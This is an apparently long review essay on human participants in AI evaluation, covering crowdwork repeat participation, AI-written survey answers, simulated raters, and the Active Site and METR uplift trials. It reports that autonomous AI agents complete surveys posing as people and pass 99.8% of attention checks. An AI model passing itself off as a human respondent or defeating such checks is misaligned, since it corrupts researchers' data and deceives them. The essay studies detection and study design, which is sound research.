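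Scraped sets are also harder to interpret. Tests on *FACET* suggested that programs for detecting people work better on lighter skin, while tests on FHIBE suggested the reverse. When Xiang and colleagues used FHIBE's labels to select pictures in which most of the body was visible, the difference by skin tone was no longer significant. Hidden limbs seem to have caused much of the apparent bias. A larger dataset without detailed labels would have given a more precise estimate of the gap without showing that it was misleading.

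Because FHIBE is the easier test, a failure on it is more informative than a pass. A face detector that misses older people standing in front of the camera has a problem the developer needs to fix, but one that finds them all still needs to be tested on crowds and in bad light. Companies could pay people for those pictures too, since FHIBE's costs, though high for a university, are small for a large technology company.

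FHIBE's limits on use may be harder to overcome than its small size. Its terms prohibit using it to test tools for law enforcement and some high-risk uses in work, education, immigration and law. These limits follow what participants agreed to, but they exclude systems whose errors can make someone lose a job or their freedom. *FairLens*, which appeared ten months after FHIBE, tests models in professional, legal and clinical situations. Its 1,505 faces come from an older dataset with only two genders and a catch-all racial category called "Other".

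## Repeat participants and AI-written answers on crowdwork platforms

People remember tasks they have done before, so a study of first reactions needs naive participants, who have not seen the task, the answer or the manipulation. Prior exposure is an especially serious problem in persuasion tests, but even a dull task can teach people what the researchers want to know.

### Separate groups or the same people

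Two benchmarks from 2026 used opposite designs for their human baselines. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) tested whether AI agents respect websites' bans on scraping, the automated copying of their content. For comparison, they gave Prolific workers in the US 15 websites each and asked them to press "Scrape this site" or "Do not scrape". The six conditions combined two kinds of website (with or without a ban on scraping) with three kinds of instructions (neutral, with links to the site's rules, or with those links and a legal warning). The study used a between-person design, with 30 people in each condition and nobody allowed to join more than one.

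*M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models cooperate and deceive in 24 games. It used a within-person design in which each of 50 people recruited through Alibaba Cloud's crowdwork platform played every game, with and without chat.

| | ScrapeBench | M3-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| People | 180 | 50 |
| Conditions per person | 1 of 6 | all 48 |
| Time per person | 20–40 minutes | 10–12 hours over several days |
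| Pay | $9 flat | CNY 25 an hour (about $3.50) |
| Total pay | $1,620 | CNY 12,500–15,000 (about $1,800–2,100) |

ScrapeBench's total was $2,160, including $540 in Prolific fees. M3-Bench would have needed 2,400 people to have 50 new participants for each version of each game.

ScrapeBench had a good reason to exclude repeat participants. Its consent form was headed "Web Information Collection" and described a study of how people browse. Only the debriefing revealed the real purpose and that the scrape button just displayed a saved copy of the page. Anyone who returned for a second condition would have known that a legal warning carried no real consequences.

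Some people are more cautious than others, and in a between-person design this variation adds noise to the comparison. If each person does both conditions, most of the variation cancels out. The exact amount depends on the correlation *r* between people's scores in the two conditions.

Let σ² be the variance of scores in each condition. With *N* people split into two equal groups, the variance of the estimated difference is 4σ²/*N*. With *M* people who each do both, it is 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*M*. Setting the two equal gives

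*N*/*M* = 2/(1 − *r*)

If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at *r* = 0.5, separate groups need four times as many people for the same precision, so 50 people who do both conditions give the same precision as 200 who do one each. The ratio is ten at *r* = 0.8 and two at *r* = 0. At *r* = 0, having everyone do both conditions halves recruitment but saves no working time, because each person does twice as much.

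The formula assumes that doing the first condition does not affect how people respond in the second. Suppose separate groups refuse to scrape 49% of prohibited sites under neutral instructions and 65% under the legal warning, which is roughly what ScrapeBench found. If one group instead does both and everyone starts with the neutral version, any boredom or practice gets mixed up with the effect of the warning. Researchers usually reverse the order for half the people, which cancels a change that is equally large in both orders.

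Balancing the order of the two conditions doesn't cancel a carryover effect that is stronger in one direction. People who read the warning first will probably remember it when they get the neutral instructions. If they then refused 61% of sites, the neutral average would rise to 55%, and the measured effect of the warning would fall from 16 points to 10. Recruiting more people would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. The team could keep only each person's first session, but that would turn the study back into a between-person one and discard half the data, losing the expected saving from testing each person twice.

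M3-Bench is vulnerable to this problem. Its games include the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other although both do better if they cooperate, and a ten-round version with the same payoffs. A player who is betrayed in one may well be warier in the other. The protocol for the human baseline limits sessions to two hours to reduce fatigue, but it doesn't mention the order of the games. The AI models played independent episodes, so a person on her fortieth game had experience that the models lacked. The human scores may be good enough as a rough reference, but not for fine comparisons between games.

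ScrapeBench has a smaller version of the problem, because each person made 15 decisions. A cautious person tends to refuse repeatedly, so 15 answers from her carry less information than one answer each from 15 people. Imperial and colleagues calculate that this inflates the variance 5.69 times for prohibited sites, so the 450 decisions in each condition are equivalent to about 79 independent ones. The published test of whether the instructions mattered gives exactly the same result as treating all the decisions as independent. Dividing its statistic of 24.19 by 5.69 leaves 4.25, short of the 5.99 needed for significance. This correction is rough, and the warning may well have worked, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported p-value of under 0.001 suggests.

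### A small pool of experienced workers

Between-person designs use up more people, and the supply can be much smaller than a platform's membership. In *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015) estimated that a typical laboratory could reach about 7,300 workers in three months, at a time when Amazon advertised 500,000. They pooled 114,460 sessions from seven laboratories and applied a method that ecologists use to count fish.

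The simplest example of the method uses two surveys that ran on the platform at about the same time. The first reached 9,950 workers and the second 3,014, of whom 1,839 (61%) had also taken the first. If the first survey reached the same share of all available workers, the whole population was 9,950 ÷ 0.61, or about 16,300. Keen workers are more likely to take both surveys, which makes the population look smaller than it is. In the main analysis, though, leaving out the most frequent participants hardly changed the estimate.

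About half of the workers left and were replaced within seven months, and the average laboratory gained access to roughly 1,900 new workers a quarter. A laboratory that needed 1,000 naive participants per experiment would run out after seven experiments, and newcomers would then supply fewer than two experiments a quarter. Higher pay didn't enlarge the pool, but posting larger batches of work did. Stewart and colleagues suspect that the most active workers take small batches before others see them.

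These figures are more than ten years old, and Prolific's pool is now far larger. Prolific can still run short of participants when a study recruits from only one country, as it did for the large UK persuasion study.

In *Using Nonnaive Participants Can Reduce Effect Sizes* (2015), Chandler, Paolacci and colleagues had people do the same 12 psychology tasks twice, between a few days and a month apart. The average effect fell from 0.82 to 0.63 standard deviations the second time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Watch Out for the Experienced Study Participant*. A study would need about 70% more people to detect the smaller effect equally reliably.

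The drop was largest among people who switched conditions. Seeing both versions may have helped them work out the point of the experiment, but the researchers found no direct evidence for this or any other explanation.

Repeat participation doesn't weaken results on every task. Nine well-known experiments on perception, memory and language produced effects just as large when the same Mechanical Turk workers repeated them a few days later. The workers got faster, but knowing the procedure didn't reveal what the researchers expected. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* also argues that few studies have shown changed behaviour on Mechanical Turk, although experienced workers score higher on a common reasoning test.

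That test includes a well-known puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The answer is five cents. *Upon Repeated Reflection* describes an experiment in which 62 people saw 50 variants of the puzzle. Of the 48 who started out wrong, only 10 improved. Most of these people learned little from repetition alone, but someone who looks up the answer learns it at once.

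In AI evaluation, the risk of using repeat participants depends on the task. It is probably safe to have the same people mark photographs as blurred, but riskier to have them judge whether a chatbot is lying, because a rater who has been told the answer once will look for the same trick again.

### Exclusion lists

An exclusion list bars people who took part in specified earlier studies. ScrapeBench used Prolific's built-in setting, which checks account identifiers instead of relying on participants' memories. People often forget which studies they have taken part in. Boyes (2016), in *Brain power*, quotes Chandler and colleagues' warning that self-reports miss some earlier participants, including some whose behaviour had changed a lot.

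The main limitation is that a laboratory can list only the participants it knows about. In Stewart and colleagues' data, 36% of workers had taken part in studies by more than one of the seven laboratories, and hundreds of other laboratories used the platform. Past participants are even harder to identify on another platform, because the same person has a different identifier there. A list also doesn't exclude people who use a second account or have read about the study. *Upon Repeated Reflection* reports a finding that 60% of workers used online forums, though most forums discourage people from revealing experimental details.

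Exclusion lists can also be too strict. Chandler, Mueller and Paolacci (2014), in *Nonnaïveté among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, found that workers often join several related experiments and that researchers exclude too many people. Excluding everyone who has ever rated a chatbot would bias the sample toward people unusually new to crowdwork. It makes more sense to exclude only people who have seen the particular trick or answer.

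Another option is to recruit from commercial survey panels. *Online panels in social science research* points out that their members also complete many studies, but seldom the kind that behavioural scientists run.

None of this fixes the incentives. A team that deceives its participants gets its result but leaves the next team with more suspicious participants, which Stewart and colleagues call a commons dilemma. A shared register of who has seen which manipulation would help, but it would have to recognise the same person across platforms, which few workers would welcome.

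### How common AI-written answers are

An exclusion list can't stop eligible workers from using a chatbot to do the task. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 33% to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they asked to summarise medical abstracts had used a language model. The estimate doesn't apply to crowdwork in general, because the study had only 44 workers and summarising is the kind of task people give to chatbots. But the study showed that researchers could no longer assume a person had written the text they received.

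Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that completes whole surveys on its own. The agent kept up a consistent persona and passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a person.

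The experiment showed what an agent can do, not how many agents are taking surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others overstate the threat and lump different risks together. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific and another has advised the company, so they have an interest in reassuring customers, but they are right to separate the risks.

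*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (October 2026), the newest evidence, estimates that autonomous agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms. It considers workers consulting a chatbot partway through a task to be a more likely problem. It cites earlier estimates of such help that ranged from 0% to 35%, but these relied on workers' own reports or on detection software that makes mistakes.

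The October study used a better method. Besides surveying 2,500 Prolific workers in the US, UK and Canada, it matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 regular users with their records of submitted work. AI help was rare and concentrated, but researchers routinely approved the submissions that contained it. A worker's approval rate, which many studies use as a filter, is therefore a poor indicator of whether she uses AI.

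The 408 people had donated their ChatGPT histories earlier, so they couldn't have changed their behaviour for this study. The true rate could still be somewhat higher, because people with something to hide may have been less willing to donate and the histories don't show the use of other chatbots. A low average is also less reassuring if AI help is concentrated in the kind of task a particular team is running.

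The share of AI-assisted responses seems to depend heavily on the platform. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) found that under 10% of responses on Prolific were AI-assisted, compared with over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Their surveys had only 250 participants in total, so the exact rates are uncertain, but sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that wide.

### When human judgement is the standard

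AI-written answers do more damage in studies that use human judgement to grade an AI model than in opinion polls, where they are one source of error among many. In the grading studies, they bias the results towards the model being tested.

Suppose people would label 40% of a chatbot's replies harmful, while another AI model would label only 20% harmful. If 30% of the "human" labels secretly came from that model, the measured rate would be 34%, and the chatbot would look safer than people actually judge it to be.

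AI-written labels also hide disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose one group would object to 50% of the replies and another to 30%. If both groups hand 30% of their labeling to the same model, and it objects to 20% of the replies, their rates become 41% and 27%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 14. A dataset like DICES, which was built to capture such differences, would lose much of its value.

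Ordinary quality control could make the problem worse, because many teams treat agreement between raters as a sign of care, and raters who consult the same chatbot will agree closely.

Human baselines have a similar weakness. ScrapeBench asked participants to describe each website in a sentence or two and let some of them open long terms of service. Participants may have been tempted to use a chatbot for either task, and the account of the human study doesn't mention a check for this. If some participants asked an AI whether they were allowed to scrape, the human baseline partly reflects AI judgments.

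Some kinds of AI help are worse than others. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) distinguishes answers that a person writes and AI revises, answers that AI writes in full, and surveys that an agent completes alone. Someone who uses a chatbot only to correct her grammar has still supplied the judgement. The study trains its detectors on surveys from before 2020 to be certain that the human answers came from people. This is sensible, but people who now read AI text every day may no longer write as they did then.

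### Countermeasures and their price

Researchers can ask people not to use AI, block copying and pasting, or record keystrokes to see whether an answer was entered all at once. Xu and Malkin found that their measures reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the data. Perhaps some people who would have used a chatbot wrote poor answers themselves instead. Xu and Malkin still recommend recording keystrokes.

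Platforms have added their own checks. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a legal research paper, cites a test by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Almost no respondents connected from the kind of server address that agents tend to use. Detection software classified all 456 comments from the paper's own survey as human.

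That sounds decisive, but the value of the video check depends on how many agents there are. Of 1,000 respondents, suppose 1% are agents:

- Of the 990 people, about 20 fail the check.
- Of the 10 agents, about 8 fail.

At today's rates, the check removes more than two people for every agent. If agents made up 20% of 1,000 participants, it would remove 166 of the 200 agents and only 16 people, which would be an excellent result. The check is a useful precaution even now, as long as people who fail it can appeal and still get paid. The share of agents that pass, now 17%, will probably rise as agents improve. The check also doesn't catch a person who watches the video herself and then asks a chatbot the next question.

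The people who fail these checks are unlikely to be a random sample. A video is hard for someone who is blind or has a slow connection, and a person who uses a privacy service may appear to connect from a server. Identity checks also exclude people who lack suitable documents or a camera, or who don't want a company to measure their face. Outlier's workers complained about keystroke recording, among other practices. A safety test that screened its raters in these ways could lose people whose views are already hard to collect.

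Proof of identity helps against duplicate accounts because it shows who owns each account, but the owner can still paste in an AI's answer. For studies that need verified people, M3-Bench has a reasonable arrangement in which the platform may require a real, verified account while the researchers see only a pseudonym.

For important judgements, a supervised session is probably better than more software. It costs more and reaches fewer people, but researchers don't have to guess who wrote the answers.

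### Simulated participants

If some participants are already passing questions to a language model, researchers could ask the model to simulate participants instead of recruiting people. This is cheap and fast, and no one has to read violent text.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the personas of survey respondents and asked how warmly they felt towards social and political groups. The average answers were close to those of a real American survey. But the answers varied too little, the relationships between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong, and small changes in wording shifted the results.

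Later tests found similar weaknesses. On SimBench, the 2025 benchmark that draws partly on the DICES ratings, the best model scored about 41 out of 100 for imitating how groups of people answer. Models did worse on questions that divide people and when imitating specific demographic groups. The small model in Google's DIVE study was also a poor substitute for human raters. The models of late 2026 are much stronger and may well do better, particularly at predicting average answers. But safety teams pay for human raters mainly to learn about disagreement and minority views, where simulation has been weakest.

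Better imitation would still leave the problem of independence. Averaging many raters works because their mistakes differ. If the errors of *n* raters correlate at ρ, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent raters. With ρ = 0.3, a thousand simulated raters are worth about 3.3, and a million are worth no more. The personas may have different names and ages, but one model writes all their answers. If that model fails to see why an insult is offensive, the whole panel is likely to miss it. When the model under test comes from the same developer or learned from similar data, it may share the blind spot and pass.

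A simulation also can't easily show researchers that they asked the wrong question, the way DIVE's raters did in their comments. A model can generate similar comments, but researchers would have to ask real people whether those comments were true.

Simulated participants are useful for trying out a questionnaire, spotting confusing instructions or checking that the analysis code runs. Using them for these jobs spares real people some tedious work and saves naive participants for the study itself.

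Simulated raters can't replace consent, because there is nobody to give it. When a language model plays a 60-year-old Black woman, nobody has asked any such woman whether she accepts the risk of the product under test, and none can refuse to take part, complain about the question or withdraw the answer later.

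## Novices in a laboratory trial: Active Site

Researchers can't use simulated participants to measure what people can do with their hands. AI developers and governments want to know whether a chatbot could coach an untrained person through the laboratory work needed to make a dangerous virus. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post by one of the trial's organisers for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But a written test doesn't show whether a beginner could act on the answers. To find out, researchers run an uplift study, in which they give some people access to AI and compare their performance with that of a control group without it.

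Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a large study of this kind, with 153 participants, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Earlier public studies with hands-on laboratory work were rare, and most were short or had no more than ten participants.

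### Recruitment, pay and oversight

The team advertised at universities around Boston, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events. Applicants had to be adults, available for all eight weeks, and able to follow written safety rules in English. They could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone gave written consent, and Advarra, an outside ethics board, approved the protocol and each later change to it.

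The participants were new to laboratory work, but most were not new to science. Hong and colleagues report that 81% were undergraduates and half came from biological fields. At the end of the trial, 127 of them took a reasoning test and averaged about 115, compared with 100 for the general population, so the typical participant scored higher than roughly five in six people. Participants with higher scores were more likely to succeed at one of the main tasks, so a group closer to the national average would probably have done worse, with or without AI.

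Participants earned an hourly wage, plus a bonus if they completed the protocol. Anyone who withdrew kept the pay for time already spent, which is fairer than PRISM's rule that people who left a stage early got nothing for that stage. The paper's account of pay omits the hourly rate and the size of the bonus.

Participants worked on the study's laptops and phones, and software recorded which programs they used, which windows were active and for how long. The team also kept their search histories and chats with the AI models. Outlier's workers complained about similar monitoring, but the risk to privacy was smaller in this study. Participants used the devices only during sessions, and the team had blocked email and messaging apps, so the software was unlikely to capture a private message.

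Sentinel Bio, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum funded the trial. The Forum is an industry body whose members include the companies whose models were tested, and staff from those companies helped with design and operations. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publication and authorised it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had one representative on the board. Hong and colleagues write that funders had no authority over the design.

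A body funded by AI developers therefore had a say in whether the results were released, and the results were fairly good news for those developers. But biasing the results would have been hard, because the team registered its main outcome in advance, an independent statistician assigned people to groups, and the staff who scored the work didn't know who had used AI.

### The tasks and the results

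The trial had 39 four-hour weekday sessions. Participants attempted five tasks in basic laboratory technique, three of which formed a main series that stood in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The team used harmless materials, chosen so that the tasks did not combine into a single working process. Participants had safety training but no teacher or written protocol. They had to work out the methods and choose their own supplies from a list.

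Half of the novices could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block some biology questions. The control group could use only the internet. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI before learning which group they were in.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| People | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the main sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
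| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 64 | 64 |

AI made no detectable difference to the main outcome. This analysis included the 25 people who did not meet the attendance rule and counted them as failures unless they had succeeded before leaving. Among the 128 who met the rule, the gap between the groups in success at growing cells was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and statistically significant. This result is weak evidence by itself, because the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

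Other results also suggested a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. After seeing how few people had succeeded, Hong and colleagues chose to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, calls the results a positive trend but notes that they are not statistically significant.

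The main comparison rests on nine successes, which is too few to show much. When planning the trial, the team assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the sequence. Experts and experienced forecasters in a companion study predicted lower rates, 12% and 27%, but these were still far too high. At the control group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. A rough calculation suggests that a 90% chance would have required about 870 people.

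The trial is therefore good evidence that AI did not have a very large effect in mid-2025, though it may still have had a smaller one. The trial also showed that beginners fail at this work far more often than the experts expected, which makes the next trial easier to plan.

### Why the same people cannot take part again

Repeating the trial with a newer model would require new participants. The 39 sessions come to 156 hours, or nearly four working weeks, so anyone who attended regularly now has more experience than the entry rule allows. The original participants know the equipment and the tasks, and some of them know which approaches work. If they did better with the new model, practice could easily be the reason. Reversing the order for half of them, the usual remedy for carryover, wouldn't remove the experience they already have.

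Repeating the trial at the same size would require 153 new participants, each scheduled for 156 hours, or about 23,900 participant-hours in total. The first trial cost $1.9 million, about $12,400 per participant, and took a team of four more than a year. METR's post argues that skilled staff are a greater obstacle than money, since some written biology tests have cost as much as the trial.

The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker written tests for models released in between. That would take about 47,700 participant-hours a year, and each trial would shrink the local supply of eligible beginners. Even then, it would be difficult to keep up with new models. Four leading models came out during the first trial, and Active Site gave its AI group two new ones, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, in the trial's last few weeks. Everyone in that group got them at the same time,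 so the comparison with the control group is still fair. But it measures the effect of access to a changing set of models, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them.

### Better models or better users

Recruiting new participants creates another problem, because they will have had more practice with AI than people did in 2025. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could have commented on it. Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. A similar group of students recruited two years later might use the same model much better.

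Suppose that a trial in 2025 and another in 2027 produce these success rates:

| | Internet only | 2025 model | 2027 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited in 2025 | 10% | 15% | – |
| People recruited in 2027 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

People recruited in 2027 gain 8 percentage points from the old model (middle column), 3 more than people did in 2025. Those 3 points come from changes in the participants or in the rest of the internet. The new model adds another 10, for a total gain of 18. If the second trial tested only the new model, the benefit of AI would appear to have grown from 5 points to 18, and all 13 extra points would look like progress in the model.

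At 75 people per group, the extra group raises the total from 150 to 225 people and from 23,400 to 35,100 scheduled hours. It also requires the old model to still be available, and companies often retire models. METR's post also suggests a continuous trial that recruits as new models come out. This could work well if some people in each wave used the previous model, because researchers could then compare each model with its predecessor on similar people.

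Some decisions don't require separating the two causes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of a human-caused outbreak would be twice as high. Whether the models or their users improved hardly matters for that estimate, but it matters a lot to a company deciding whether to release a particular model, or to a regulator deciding whether that model needs stronger safeguards.

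### Old records and computer-based trials

Researchers can reuse the participants' records, though they can't run the trial again with the same people. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes how the nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND examined the AI group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The analysis focused on a task whose first step, choosing the right materials, requires only a computer.

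According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 12 in 29 (41%). The original analysis put it at 12 in 56 (21%), which made manual skill look like the main obstacle. It counted 56 people as having chosen correctly, but many of them had ordered several items, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

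Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the trial's weak result to bad advice from the models. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly written questions better, so a new trial could find a larger benefit. This is plausible, but transcripts can't confirm it. A new model can answer a question that someone typed in 2025, but that person can't react to the new answer, ask a better follow-up question or try the method at the bench. The 29 may also have been the most capable members of the group, in which case good advice would have helped the others less than the 41% suggests.

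Researchers can also test novices without a laboratory. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer, with AI or with the internet alone. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. On three of the four sets that had expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better still when they worked alone, which suggests that the novices' involvement made the results worse.

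This effect is far larger than anything Active Site found, but the two results are compatible. On a computer, a novice can succeed by passing on the model's answer. In a laboratory, she also has to carry out the model's instructions, notice when something has gone wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Computer-based trials are therefore a good test of whether a model's knowledge reaches beginners, but they are a poor measure of what beginners can make.

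### The interviews with practitioners

Other teams have run into the same difficulties. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in the RAND-led study *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, report interviews held in July and August 2025 with 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. The interviews covered 16 studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity and software. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants, the largest nearly 5,000, and the median was 110. Most relied on convenience samples, recruiting through partner organisations, social media or direct approaches.

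The interviews are useful because much of this work is never published, but they draw on a small group. Only 16 of the 53 people contacted agreed to take part, and just one worked at an AI company. Four of the interview study's ten authors also worked on the Active Site trial. Two co-wrote the trial's paper and two helped with its design and operations, so the paper and the interviews are not fully independent evidence.

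Seven of the studies tried to measure how AI might help an attacker. Researchers can't recruit bioterrorists, so they use stand-ins such as students or professionals. Specialists can also be too expensive to recruit, and one team that wanted to study lawyers used law students instead. Practitioners warned that a stand-in's motives and limits differ from those of a real attacker.

Participants in Active Site's trial had both advantages and disadvantages compared with real attackers. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of supplies, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But they worked alone for four hours a day and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could spend a year on it or find an experienced partner. The absolute success rates are therefore weak evidence about real attackers. The difference between the two groups is more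 useful, but only if AI helps a motivated criminal about as much as it helps a student doing summer work.

A control group becomes contaminated when its members use AI despite the rules. One practitioner compared this with a drug trial, where people who aren't given the drug usually can't get it. Chatbots, by contrast, are free and available on any phone.

Contamination makes AI look less helpful than it is, and in a misuse study this makes it look safer than it is. Suppose 10% of people succeed without AI and 30% succeed with it. If a quarter of the control group secretly uses AI and benefits as much as the AI group, the control group's success rate rises to 15%, and the measured benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 15.

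Active Site blocked AI tools on its devices and network, including the AI summaries in search results, and kept the two groups in separate rooms. It also banned participants from studying the tasks at home, a rule that is much harder to enforce. In the exit survey, four of the 76 control participants admitted to occasional use of AI. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. The true number may be higher, since participants had nothing to gain by admitting it. But with so few successes in either group, AI use by control participants is unlikely to be the main reason for the weak result.

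Practitioners suggested an amnesty, letting participants admit after the study, without penalty, that they broke the rules. This is sensible, especially when people fear losing a bonus. It works best as a surprise, because participants who expect an amnesty have less reason to obey the rules. Removing people who confess from the control group could bias the comparison, because they may be more determined than the rest, and equally determined people would remain in the AI group. Researchers should therefore keep everyone in the main analysis and run a second analysis to check whether the cheating affected the results.

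Rewards for success create a similar difficulty. They make participants try harder, as a real attacker would, but they also give the control group a reason to cheat.

### Teaching, pressure and secrecy

An uplift study about misuse has to let people practise skills that somebody could misuse. Active Site limited the danger by using harmless materials and tasks that did not fit together, and a biosafety committee oversaw the work. Many biology students learn the same techniques anyway, and only nine people completed the main sequence. The added risk to the public was probably very small.

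That reasoning is less reassuring for studies that may follow. METR's post argues that researchers should start testing whether AI helps teams of experts with new designs, and accepts that this work needs more oversight. Participants who succeeded would leave with knowledge that few people have. Active Site's published entry rules include no background check, which seems reasonable for a trial of basic techniques but would be hard to defend in a trial of expert teams working on new designs.

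The completion bonus raises the Belmont Report's concern about undue influence. Hourly pay that people keep if they leave is a good protection, but the bonus still gives someone who is tired of the work in week six a reason to stay, and that reason grows stronger as the end approaches. A student who turned down another summer job for the trial may also have nowhere else to earn. Readers can't judge how much pressure the bonus created without knowing the amount. The bonus also had a scientific purpose, because people who left early counted as failures and many departures could have ruined the comparison. Paying the same sum in instalments every two weeks would keep most of the incentive and make it easier to leave.

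Secrecy also affects what participants can be told. The Common Rule requires a consent form to explain a study's purpose. A form that mentioned fears of biological weapons might scare off ordinary applicants and attract people with bad intentions, while a vague one would leave participants unaware of what they were contributing to. Hong and colleagues don't describe how they handled this in their form. A fair compromise would be to say that the study measures whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that could be misused, without explaining which steps matter most.

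Three of the 16 studies covered in the RAND-led interviews will probably never be published, for commercial or security reasons. One practitioner complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week for a task. Without that information, readers can't tell whether the model didn't help or the test was too short. Practitioners proposed giving sensitive details only to vetted readers and asking advisory boards to review what can be made public. Active Site has shown that a team can publish a great deal, including its analysis code.

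### The 2026 trial guidelines

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects 33 recommendations for trials that measure how AI affects people. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, doesn't cover such trials. Nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research, but they are a useful checklist. Active Site's trial meets some of them and misses others:

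| Guideline | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|
| Measure expertise and AI skill before assigning groups | Collected baseline surveys in the fifth session |
| Balance the groups on expertise and AI skill | Balanced them only on morning or afternoon sessions |
| Record what participants actually used | Logged chats, searches and computer activity |
| Keep everyone in the main analysis | Did so |
| Flag support from companies whose products are under test | Named the funders and company staff, but declared no competing interests |
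| Require p < 0.005 for new claims | Used 0.05, in one direction only |

The first two rows matter most for repeat trials. If every team measured AI skill the same way before its trial began, researchers could compare a group from 2025 with one from 2027 and adjust for at least part of the difference between them. The guidelines also list prior exposure as a possible ground for exclusion, call for a clear withdrawal process, and recommend checking whether more people leave one group than the other.

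Some of the guidelines' advice is poorly suited to biosecurity. They recommend reporting harms to participants, such as over-reliance on AI and loss of skills, but their list omits the risk that participants gain skills they could misuse. They recommend sharing data and AI prompts publicly, which could mean publishing instructions whose risk the study was designed to assess. They also recommend offering AI to the control group afterwards, which is fair in most trials and may attract people who dislike working without AI. A team like Active Site, however, should offer the ordinary product and not the version without safety filters.

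The stricter threshold for statistical significance would make false alarms rarer but would require many more participants. Under Active Site's original assumptions, which proved far too optimistic, a two-sided test at 0.005 would have needed about 280 beginners instead of 150.

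## Developers who decline to work without AI: METR

Active Site could keep its control group away from AI because the participants were beginners working in a supervised laboratory. A control group is harder to find among experienced programmers, many of whom now use AI all day. METR, which published the proposal for twice-yearly laboratory trials, ran into this problem when it tested whether AI speeds up software development. It runs these experiments partly to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research, which could set off a feedback loop.

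### Tasks assigned by coin flip

A programmer can't usefully fix the same bug twice, once with AI and once without, because after the first attempt she knows the answer. METR's solution was to compare different tasks done by the same person. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe the first experiment, which worked like this:

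1. Each developer listed real jobs, such as bugs to fix, from an open-source project (one whose code is public) that she already worked on. Jobs were meant to take two hours or less.
2. She forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip assigned each job to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed".
4. She did the jobs in any order, usually recorded her screen, and reported her time.

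When AI was allowed, she could use any tool she liked, or none. Because she wrote the list before the coin flip, AI could not change which jobs entered the comparison. The analysis fits the equation

log *T* = α + β·AI + δ·log *F* + ε

where *T* is the time a job took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *F* is her forecast without AI, which adjusts for difficulty. The percentage change due to AI is e^β − 1.

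METR found developers through its professional networks, Reddit, and messages to active contributors to popular projects. It paid them $150 an hour for work they mostly wanted to do anyway. METR explained in its advertisement that developers would not be allowed to use AI on some tasks, and it gave them a consent form at a kickoff meeting. The paper doesn't reprint the form or mention an ethics board. METR promised not to show the screen recordings to people outside the organisation, and it named a project only if the developer agreed.

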